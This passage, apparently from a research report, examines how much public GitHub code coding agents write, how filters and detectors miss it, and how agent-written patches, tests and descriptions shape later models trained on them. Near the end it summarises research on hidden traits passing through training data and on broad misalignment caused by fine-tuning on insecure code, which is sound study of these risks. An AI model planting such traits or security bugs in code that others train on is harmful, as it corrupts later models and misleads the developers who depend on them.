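A search for only configuration files, or only commits that carry an agent's name, would miss some agents almost entirely. Only four projects in the first snapshot contained Aider's configuration file, although hundreds of developers were using Aider. Thousands of projects contained a Cursor configuration file, but no commits carried Cursor's name.

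The wrong matches mostly came from words with other meanings. An early search for "codex" found commits about repositories and data fields of that name, and a search of author names for "Claude" found people called Claude. Khosravani and Mockus couldn't check the December 2024 matches because they no longer had the files. The Replit figure for that month looks doubtful. All 385,668 commits in it matched the phrase "Generated by Replit", but the same phrase matched only four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Adding a second phrase that Replit uses raised the later count to 312,705.

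### What a bot-account search misses

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes commits from its own account. More often, the developer is the author and the agent adds a line to the commit message crediting Claude as co-author. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by searching for both the account and the commit messages. Searching for the account alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of that total.

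Khosravani and Mockus call the combined figure a lower bound, because a commit with no signature looks like any other commit by the same developer. However, a quarter of the message matches they checked from this snapshot were wrong. They don't give a separate error rate for Claude Code, but even if a quarter of its message matches were wrong, the bot account would still have revealed less than 5% of the correct ones.

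A signature also doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus judged that 139 of 146 correct message matches were the agent's own commits and seven were human commits that credited an agent. They based these judgements on the commit message and the project's address, which can't establish who wrote the code, and they advise readers to treat such commits as "agent-touched".

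The October 2025 snapshot contained 1,127,201 commits from GitHub Copilot's autonomous agent, in 85,739 projects. Claude Code came second, in 17,295 projects. Replit was third, ahead of Devin (215,998 commits) and Google's Jules (209,911). For comparison, Dependabot had 475,379 commits. Searches for Claude Code, Codex and other agents of 2025 found nothing in the December 2024 snapshot, so their commits appeared in the record within about ten months.

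Khosravani and Mockus count 886,122 Claude Code commits from December 2025 to April 2026, half of the 1.77 million from the agents they list. The list leaves out Copilot's agent, which had the most commits in the previous snapshot, so Claude Code's share of all agent commits was probably lower. The totals are also unreliable for measuring growth, because Khosravani and Mockus describe them both as counts for a separate period and as cumulative counts.

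They do give monthly shares for the 315,426 projects with at least one agent commit in this period. Agents' share of commits there, excluding other bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The recognised share across all projects must be lower, since the other projects had no recognised agent commits. Part of the rise comes from how the projects were chosen, because a project that first used an agent in March also counts in the December figure, when its share was zero.

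In the same months, 21,078 projects contained Claude configuration files, and 63.6% of those projects also had a commit signed by Claude. In the others, developers may have used Claude without the signature, or set it up and never used it.

### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

Researchers can count pull requests instead of commits. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests written by five agents across 116,211 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared this collection with their own counts from the October 2025 snapshot.

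| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The commit counts run a few months later than the pull requests, but that can't explain a reversal this large. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the reversal to how people use each agent. Codex and Cursor can work on a company's servers and deliver a finished pull request. Projects often combine the pull request's commits into one when merging, which removes the agent's name from the commit record. Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own computer and signs the commits it makes there. Those commits may go straight into the project, or into a pull request whose description doesn't mention the agent.

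The two methods also find different projects. Within AIDev's period, commits revealed 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, while AIDev has 1,915 and missed 79% of those found through commits. Commits revealed only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev has pull requests from Codex. Devin, which leaves traces in both commits and pull requests, was the exception, with 3,657 repositories found by both methods.

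The kind of work agents do also looks different in samples of pull requests than in samples of commits. New features make up 43.0% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, compared with 29.4% of human ones. Among Claude Code's signed commits, 55.4% have a message with words such as "fix", compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Devin's work shows the same difference. Among those with a standard type label, features make up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that the type of work depends more on how people deploy an agent than on which agent it is. The two Devin samples come from different sets of repositories, so differences between the projects may explain some of the gap.

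A dataset of merged pull requests will therefore contain a different mix of agents' work from a dataset of ordinary commits, which Jain and colleagues used for R2E-Gym. Neither count shows how many of Claude Code's 850,157 commits ended up in a merged pull request.

### The missing figure for merged pull requests

There is no sound estimate of the share of merged pull requests that agents wrote. The published percentages measure different things, and few measure merged pull requests.

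The most careful figures count projects that have adopted a coding agent. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of more than 50 agents and estimates that 22.20% to 28.66% had adopted one by 21 February 2026. An earlier version, published in January, put the range at 15.85% to 22.60% of a similar sample, and an update for the end of May puts it at 31.63% to 38.23%. A single configuration file or signed commit can be enough for a project to count. The estimate does not measure how much of a project's code an agent wrote, and the 6.7% share of commits in Khosravani and Mockus's projects suggests that it is often a small part.

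Counts of opened pull requests come closer to answering the question, but many opened pull requests are never merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from a selected part of AIDev. Projects merged 24,014 of them (71.48%), but the rate for Copilot was 43.04%. Documentation changes had the highest rate, at 84%, so easy changes make up a larger share of merged pull requests than of opened ones.

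LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild* is the only tracker that reports merged pull requests by people, agents and other bots side by side. It covers all public pull requests created on GitHub since 15 May 2025. Its running totals include 14,968,717 merged pull requests by people, about 2.36 million by ten named agents (1.8 million of them by Codex) and 8,153,685 by other bots. These agents account for 9.3% of the merged pull requests, or 13.6% if other bots are excluded.

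These percentages have three weaknesses. First, LogicStar's "human" total can include agent-written pull requests that its rules don't recognise. It counts only 17,009 opened pull requests for Claude Code, which has hundreds of thousands of signed commits. Second, the percentages are running totals, so they combine recent months with the first ones, when agents were new. Third, LogicStar notes that people use Codex mainly in repositories with ten stars or fewer, and that agents' merge rates fall in popular projects. Many training sets draw on popular projects, where the agents' share could be quite different.

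LogicStar also warns against comparing agents by merge rate. Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the work, and projects merged 93% of its closed pull requests. Copilot opens a draft without prior approval, and its rate was 77%.

Samples of recent pull requests give higher figures, but these vary widely. *Agent Trends*, from Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September 2026. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives 21% for a sample of 1,805 pull requests, and Amplifying (2026) gives 17.8% for a sample of 1,990. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such wide gaps in samples of this size, so the timing or method probably also differs. All three samples include unmerged pull requests.

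Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* attributes to coding agents 9–10% of the pull requests opened by bot accounts, not of all pull requests. It also notes that this count misses agents' work submitted from people's accounts.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports research by GitClear and GitKraken, which make developer tools. They analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found that a quarter of all commits were "AI-assisted". That term may include commits in which a developer accepted only a few suggested lines, so the figure doesn't conflict with the much lower share of commits that agents sign.

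The company DX asked developers at more than 500 organizations how much of their merged code AI had written. The average answer for early 2026 was about 30%. In a later survey, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, DX treats such answers as estimates of how much work developers hand to AI, not as measurements of code. The answers also cover companies' code, much of which is private and never reaches a public training set.

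| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LogicStar | Merged public pull requests since May 2025, from recognised agents | 13.6% without other bots, 9.3% with them |
| Amplifying | Recent public pull requests, merged or not | 17.8% to 32.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits in projects with at least one agent commit, March 2026 | 6.7% |
| LeadDev | Commits with any AI assistance | About 25% |
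| DX | Merged code in companies, by developers' own estimates | About 30% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Public projects with traces of an agent, February 2026 | 22.20% to 28.66% |

LogicStar's 13.6% is the closest available estimate of the share agents wrote. The true share across public GitHub is probably higher, because work by unrecognised agents is counted as human, but nobody has measured how much higher.

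### One keyword filter and three pull requests

SWE-RL's bot filter looks for five strings in the title, description and username. Wei and colleagues chose the strings for an archive that ends in August 2024, before most of these agents existed, so the filter would work only partly on newer training data.

The first pull request comes from an account named `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`. The filter removes it because the username contains "[bot]".

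The second is pull request 1688 in the repository Metta-AI/metta, which a developer opened from a personal account on 25 July 2025 and the project merged about an hour later. AIDev attributes it to Claude Code. The description begins with a note that the change removes an unused variable, followed by "Generated with Claude Code" and a co-author credit for Claude. None of the five strings appears in the title, the username or this part of the description, so on that evidence the filter would keep it. The filter would remove some other Claude Code pull requests in AIDev because their accounts end in "[bot]".

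For the third, suppose a developer asks an agent to fix Django's username bug in a similar project. The developer, who has turned off the agent's signature, checks the change and opens a pull request titled "Reject trailing newline in usernames". The text doesn't mention an agent, and the account belongs to a person.

| Pull request | SWE-RL's five strings | Search for known agent signatures |
|---|---|---|
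| From `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` | Removed | Found |
| Metta-AI/metta 1688 | Kept | Found |
| Username fix with the signature off | Kept | Missed |

A longer list of phrases would find the second pull request but not the third. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code has a setting that disables its traces in commits, and that Codex users can change its branch-name prefix. If the third project contained a `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for Claude Code, a trainer would know that somebody there had probably used the agent, but not which pull requests the agent wrote.

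### Recognising agents from the code itself

Sometimes the code contains a comment that credits a model. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments that mention ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools. They then used written rules, and a language model for the unclear cases, to pick out comments saying that the tool had written the code. They checked 100 files that the rules had accepted and 100 that the rules had rejected, and found that 88 and 95 of the decisions were right. For the language model, the numbers were 85 and 93. The method is fairly accurate but found only 19,816 files, because few developers write such comments. A file without one may still be a model's work.

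Other methods use statistical patterns in the code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before models could write useful code. To make matching AI examples, one model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. In random pairs of one AI-written and one human-written function, neither seen in training, the classifier gave the AI-written function the higher score 96.4% of the time.

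Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub by December 2024. The estimate is dated and covers only one language, but it suggests that archives from 2024, which contain few pull requests by agents, may still contain a good deal of code that people pasted from chatbots or accepted from autocomplete tools.

A detector that works on one set of examples often doesn't work on another. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors on code and found that they performed poorly, having been designed for ordinary prose.

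The most detailed recent test is by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*. They started with a small code model and trained two versions of it, one on human files and one on files by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Each version then estimates how likely every token in a new file is, given the text before it. The score for token $x_t$ is

$$s_t = \log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{human}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

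If the AI version gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the human version gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score points to AI. Some code, such as a closing bracket, is predictable whoever writes it, and comparing the two versions cancels that out. Xu and colleagues average the scores over the file. In a second version of the detector, another small model processes the scores in blocks of 8 or 16 lines, which helps when only part of a file comes from AI.

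At a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human files, the version of the detector with eight-line blocks found 48.4% of the AI files, averaged over six ways of producing them. It did well on files that a model wrote from start to finish, but found only 23.7% of those that mixed human and AI code.

| Share of AI lines in a mixed file | Files found |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 11.3% |
| 20–40% | 18.6% |
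| 40–60% | 22.3% |
| 60–80% | 35.0% |
| 80% or more | 48.0% |

This is a problem for anyone checking pull requests, because most of them change a few lines in existing files. The first row is probably closest to a typical bug fix.

The detector did slightly better on files by four unfamiliar models than on files by the four in its training data, as long as the same procedure had produced both. It did much worse when the procedure changed. On DroidCollection, a public benchmark from other researchers, the best version found 14.5% of the AI files at the 1% level, and 94.0% after training on that benchmark's own examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that detectors mostly learn how a particular collection was made, and that little of what they learn applies to AI code in general. On HybridCodeAuthorship, a benchmark of files that people and models wrote together, the best version found 19.1% of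 the AI files and was only slightly better than chance at identifying the AI lines.

The detector also depends heavily on comments. When Xu and colleagues removed them, the share of AI files that the simpler version found fell from 47.1% to 21.4%.

To measure false alarms on real projects, Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022 and treated every file as human-written. The different versions of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files. For single lines the rate was 17.33%, so a flagged line is weak evidence. The false-alarm rate also varied by language, and in the worst case it was about ten times the overall rate. They warn that a single threshold puts people who write in less common languages at a disadvantage.

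The test on real projects measures only false alarms. Nobody has a large set of real files in which the author of every line is known, so the researchers measured detection rates on files they generated with models. Xu and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well the detector would work in practice.

Suppose that 10% of a million files contain AI code, and that a detector finds 48% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 48,000 AI files and 9,000 human ones. Removing them would leave 943,000 files, of which 52,000, or 5.5%, would still contain AI code. If the detector found only 11.3% of the AI files, the rate for lightly edited files, 9.1% of the remaining files would contain AI code, only slightly below the original 10%.

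Even with better detectors, it won't be possible to reliably tell whether a person or an agent wrote a very short patch, because both could write the same code. For example, people fixed Django's username bug with two lines that an agent could easily have written.

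## What does an agent-written pull request teach a later model?

Filters and detectors miss much of what agents write, so some of it will remain in any recent collection of merged pull requests. Its effect on a later model depends on the training method. No experiment has measured the effect separately for each method, so we can only infer the differences from how each one works.

### Where the agent's work enters

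Supervised fine-tuning and mid-training imitate the patch directly. For one example, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the issue and the old code, and $y_t$ are the tokens of the merged patch. Nothing in this sum depends on who wrote the patch or whether it works. If an agent had fixed only one of Django's two username validators and the project had merged the result, the model would learn to fix one.

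Each token adds a term to the training loss, so a long patch has more influence than a short one. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that the median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code, 61 to 96 for four other agents, and 52 for humans. If kept in full, the median Claude Code pull request would contribute more than nine times as many changed lines as the median human one, though limits on length reduce this imbalance. In mid-training, the model usually learns to predict the rest of the document as well as the patch, including any descriptions and review comments that agents wrote.

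A similarity reward, as in SWE-RL, gives a model more credit for matching the wording of the reference patch, even where the wording has nothing to do with the fix. If an agent wrote the merged line `return x >= 0  # include zero`, a later model that wrote the same code without the comment would get a lower reward.

| Attempt | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return x >= 0` | Yes | 0.62 |
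| `return x > 0  # include zero` | No | 0.98 |

The correct attempt loses points for leaving out the comment. A person could have written the same comment, so the problem isn't specific to agents. But if one agent wrote many of the reference patches, the reward would repeatedly favor that agent's habits.

When the reward is based on tests, an agent influences the later model through the tests it wrote, because they determine which attempts count as solved. If the agent also wrote the patch, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, an agent that overlooked Django's Unicode validator would probably not test it either, so a fix that missed the validator would still earn the full reward.

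Under all three methods, an agent may also have written the issue and the code around the change. Jain and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each got nearly the same resolve rates with model-written issues as with human ones, so who wrote the issue may matter little. The surrounding code could matter more, because contributors normally follow the style of the file they are editing. A person's patch to an agent-written file may therefore still teach the model some of the agent's style.

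### How agents' code compares with human code

Kraishan compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents, taken from the selected part of AIDev, with 4,027 by people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from repositories with more than 100 stars. In 8,933 of them, a program searched the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code.

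The program found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones (odds ratio 0.63). Most of the difference came from passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. None of the eight kinds of weakness was significantly more common in the agents' code overall.

The share varied widely by agent, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code. Length explains much of Claude Code's high figure. The difference from human code per line was negligible, with an effect size of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

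*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) also found that the length of a change mattered. It used SonarQube, a tool that looks for faults without running the program, to compare the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents introduced more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared when the study adjusted for the amount of code changed. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were rarer but often severe.

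Kraishan's patterns can't confirm that a weakness is real. An early version of one pattern matched ordinary import statements, which inflated its category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. The sample also includes unmerged pull requests, so the security figures describe what agents and people submitted, which differs somewhat from what a trainer would collect.

The results on maintainability were mixed: Codex added fewer overlong lines and reminders of unfinished work than people did, though the effect was small, while Claude Code's changes had the most deeply nested code, at a median of four levels compared with three for everyone else. The median human, Codex or Devin pull request added no comments, while comments made up roughly 4% to 8% of the added lines in the median pull request by Cursor, Copilot or Claude Code. A model that imitates those three agents would probably write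 more comments.

### Does merged agent code need more repair?

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commits whose messages indicated that they reversed an earlier change.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Followed by a revert | Odds ratio compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (not significant) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (not significant) |
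| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | – |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (not significant) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Codex's low rate may partly reflect which repositories people used it in. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 8,913 came from a single repository, mochilang/mochi. Only Codex has that many pull requests in the whole collection, so most of the 8,913 are probably Codex's. Kraishan capped the number of human pull requests from each repository but doesn't describe a similar cap for agent pull requests.

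Kraishan searched the later history of the file that each pull request changed most, so the revert rates could also include commits that reversed somebody else's change to that file.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, show how much such links can overstate the problem. They took merged pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars and searched for later fixes that touched at least one of the same files within 30 days. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. Two of them labelled a sample by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each remaining fix corrected something the earlier pull request had introduced. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a confirmed fix, about a fifth of those with a possible one. A person checked a sample of Claude's confirmations and found that 90% were right.

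Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over the period that both samples covered. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 3.68% had a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This is better evidence than the revert rates, because it compares authors within projects and checks what each fix was for. It doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's result for Codex, since a project can repair a change without reversing it. The difference is small in absolute terms, at about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. Both samples end in July 2025, so they describe agents that are now more than a year old.

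For 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, the agent that did the original work also opened the fix. A trainer who replaced flawed agent-written code with its later fix, as Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend, would therefore often get more code from the same agent.

Kraishan also counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people. Per 100 changed lines, the median was 0.5 commits for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but this measure divides the commits to one file by the lines changed in all files, which lowers the figure for long pull requests.

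### Which security changes get merged

Siddiq and colleagues studied pull requests meant to improve security. They searched the titles and descriptions of agents' pull requests for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed that 1,293 were security-related. Projects merged 61.5% of the confirmed pull requests that had been closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The gap was much smaller for people, whose merge rates were 79.2% for security pull requests and 83.5% for others.

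Siddiq and colleagues attribute some of this to extra caution about agents' security work, but most of the gap disappears when they compare pull requests whose descriptions are similar in length.

| Description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36–69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The comparison with people does not adjust for the length and complexity of the agents' changes, so these may partly explain the result. Acceptance also varied by agent, from 49.6% for Copilot to 86.6% for Codex, whose security descriptions were much shorter.

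Siddiq and colleagues measured what projects accepted, and didn't check the merged code for vulnerabilities. Their most useful finding for a trainer may be how often agents combine security work with other changes. They recorded refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, in 957 cases, new or changed tests in 755 and documentation in 692. A model that imitates such patches learns to make these other changes too. Under a similarity reward, it would lose points for making only the security fix, a problem Li and colleagues also found with human repairs.

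### Tests that agents write

Agents change tests more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained agent configuration files. Of the 48,563 commits signed by agents, 23% added or changed tests, compared with 13% of the other commits. Some of those other commits may also be agents' work, since the study relied on signatures to identify them.

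Agent-written pull requests could make up a larger share of test-based training data than of merged code, because task builders discard pull requests that have no suitable test. Agents wrote 7% of the commits that changed tests in these repositories, and 17% in repositories created in 2025.

Hora and Robbes looked at mocks. A mock is a stand-in for part of a program, such as a database, that makes a test faster and more predictable. But the test then checks only how the code works with the stand-in. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Hora and Robbes detected mocks automatically by searching the names in the code for words such as "mock" and "stub", and 94 of the 100 cases they checked by hand were correct.

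A simple example shows how a mocked test can reward a wrong fix. Suppose a function called `create_user` saves usernames without checking them. An agent fixes it by calling an existing function, `is_valid`, and raising an error if the name is invalid. It also adds this test:

```python
def test_checks_username():
    with patch("accounts.is_valid") as check, patch("accounts.save"):
        create_user("alice\n")
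        check.assert_called_once_with("alice\n")
```

The `patch` commands replace `is_valid` and `save` with mocks. The old code fails the test because it never calls `is_valid`, and the agent's fix passes, so a task builder would accept this as a fail-to-pass test. But the test checks only that the code calls `is_valid`. A better test would use the real `is_valid` and require `create_user` to raise an error.

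| Attempt | Correct? | Mocked test | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call `is_valid` and raise an error if the name is invalid | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Call `is_valid`, ignore the answer and save the name | No | Pass | Fail |
| Check the characters directly, without calling `is_valid` | Yes | Fail | Pass |

With the mocked test, reinforcement learning would reward the useless second attempt and penalise the correct third one, because the assertion (the line that states what must be true) is too weak in one respect and too strict in another.

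People write tests like this too, and a mock is often the right choice. Hora and Robbes didn't measure whether agents' mocked tests miss more bugs. They cite earlier research that found some model-written tests have no assertions at all or give different results from one run to the next. A test with no assertions can detect a crash but not a wrong answer.

### Could the data carry traits that nobody can see?

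Comments and mocks are visible in the code, so a trainer can look for them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and examined when the effect occurs.

The experiment uses two copies of the same base model. One copy, the teacher, is told to love a particular animal and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. The other copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of these answers without being given the instruction. The researchers then ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

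When the animal was the wolf, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After the model was trained on the teacher's numbers, the share depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It rose to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's default prompt, and to 97.9% with one that identified the model as ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues found that other details of the training also affected the result.

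They used LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For wolves with the default prompt, the effect was strongest at a rank of 32 and weak or absent at very low and very high ranks. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also largely depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. When the researchers left the default prompt out of the test, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

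Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the small open models they tested, but it may not hold for all models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models.

Training on merged pull requests differs from these experiments in several ways. The examples come from many people and several companies' models rather than a single teacher, and many of those models don't share a base with the one being trained. The text around each patch also varies, and large-scale mid-training usually updates all the weights. The risk would be higher if a company fine-tuned a model on trajectories from another version of the same model, with the system prompt it later used in its product. These are inferences, since neither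 study used pull requests.

Emergent misalignment is a more direct concern because training on code can cause it. Nief and colleagues describe it as broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming.

A merged corpus is broader than the experiment's training data and contains less insecure code. Kraishan's program found a suspicious pattern in only 2.9% of agents' pull requests, and many of those may be harmless. It found such patterns in a larger share of human pull requests, so removing agents' work wouldn't reduce the overall rate. The experiment is more relevant to a trainer who selects vulnerable code on purpose, for example to train a model to write exploits or plant security bugs.

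### The case for keeping agents' patches

An agent's patch may be a better training example than the median human one. Projects reject many agent pull requests, and those they merge may have passed tests and review. Many human pull requests are hurried and poorly explained.

Some evidence on review supports this. *Merged, Not Measured* compares 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and projects merged nearly all of those. Without such approval, projects merged only 12% of the agent pull requests, compared with 61% of the human ones. In most of those human cases, the person who wrote the pull request also merged it. By these figures, about 81% of merged agent pull requests had outside approval, compared with about 64% of merged human ones.

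That advantage doesn't extend to every agent. The same paper notes that when the person who runs the agent can also merge its work, as is common with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, projects treat the agent's fixes like a maintainer's. Codex wrote about three quarters of the agents' merged pull requests in LogicStar's count.

A pull request may also be reviewed only by agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), this was true of 57.63% of the reviewed pull requests written by agents and 52.93% of those written by humans. A merged patch may therefore reflect another model's judgement, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

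The descriptions that agents write for their code changes can also be useful for training. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched the code slightly more closely than human descriptions did. In Zi, Wu and colleagues' *AgentPack* (2025), a collection of about 1.8 million code changes by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the median description is 383 characters long. The medians for two earlier collections of human commits are 43 and 57 characters.

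Zi and colleagues also ran the closest available test of whether agents' code makes good training data. They fine-tuned small models on 118,848 Python changes from AgentPack and compared them with models trained on an earlier set of human commits. They tested the models on HumanEvalFix, a set of short functions with planted bugs, and CanItEdit, a set of 105 editing tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

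| Model | Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Human commits | Agents' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | HumanEvalFix | 19 | 20 | 32 |
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | CanItEdit | 11 | 29 | 32 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | HumanEvalFix | 39 | 45 | 50 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | CanItEdit | 30 | 42 | 43 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEvalFix | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | CanItEdit | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | HumanEvalFix | 34 | 33 | 34 |
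| Qwen3 1.7B | CanItEdit | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The agents' changes worked better for three of the four models, with clear gains on HumanEvalFix and small ones on CanItEdit. Neither set helped Qwen3, the newest model. So training on agents' code doesn't necessarily make a model worse, and it can make a small model better at short edits.

The gains don't show that agents write better training examples than people. AgentPack's changes are much larger, with a median of 81 lines, compared with 4 and 7 in the two earlier collections of human commits. Its descriptions are also longer and its code is more recent, and any of these differences could explain the gains. Zi and colleagues collected commits that developers had pushed to GitHub, along with Codex pull requests that had been opened but not necessarily merged, so AgentPack is not a dataset of merged pull requests.

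No published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on human-written merged pull requests with the same model trained on agent-written ones, while keeping the projects, tasks and amount of data the same. The effect of authorship itself is therefore still unknown.

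## When does training on accepted model output improve a model, and when does it degrade it?

Zi and colleagues did one round of training on agents' code. If projects merge code written by the resulting models, later models may train on it, and the cycle can repeat. The best-known danger of this recursive training is model collapse, in which successive models become less accurate and lose rare patterns. But projects merge only some of the code that models write, and this selection can make the next model better. Most of the theory deals with text, images or simple statistical models, so applying it to merged code takes some inference.

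### How variety disappears without selection

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied a series of models, each trained on the unselected output of the one before. In the early stage of collapse, the model loses rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

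Models trained on model output lose information mainly by chance. Suppose one file in 10,000 uses a certain library function, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 10,000 files. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the function. The next model would then have no example to learn from, and the function would stay lost unless other data brought it back. Models can also lose information because they are too simple to represent the data or because training fits them badly.

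A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows how fast this happens. Draw n numbers from the curve, estimate its mean and variance (a measure of spread) from them, draw n new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the variance estimate is the average squared distance from that mean, it therefore comes out slightly too small each time. After k generations, the expected variance is

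$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, which halves in about 69 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance keeps its expected value constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few runs while shrinking in most. With n = 100, a typical run loses half its variance in about 70 generations.

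Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to model collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They prove that a word that occurs λ times in the original text survives k generations with probability at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, but the guaranteed minimum for a word that occurs once is only 1%. They conclude that a model trained on a lot of data could take a very long time to forget common words, provided it learns nearly as well as theory allows.

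Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and then trained a series of models, each on text that an earlier one had generated. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it, the models got only slightly worse, but those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data. They generated the text with beam search, which favors likely continuations and so may itself have caused some of the loss of variety.

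### Does new data replace the old?

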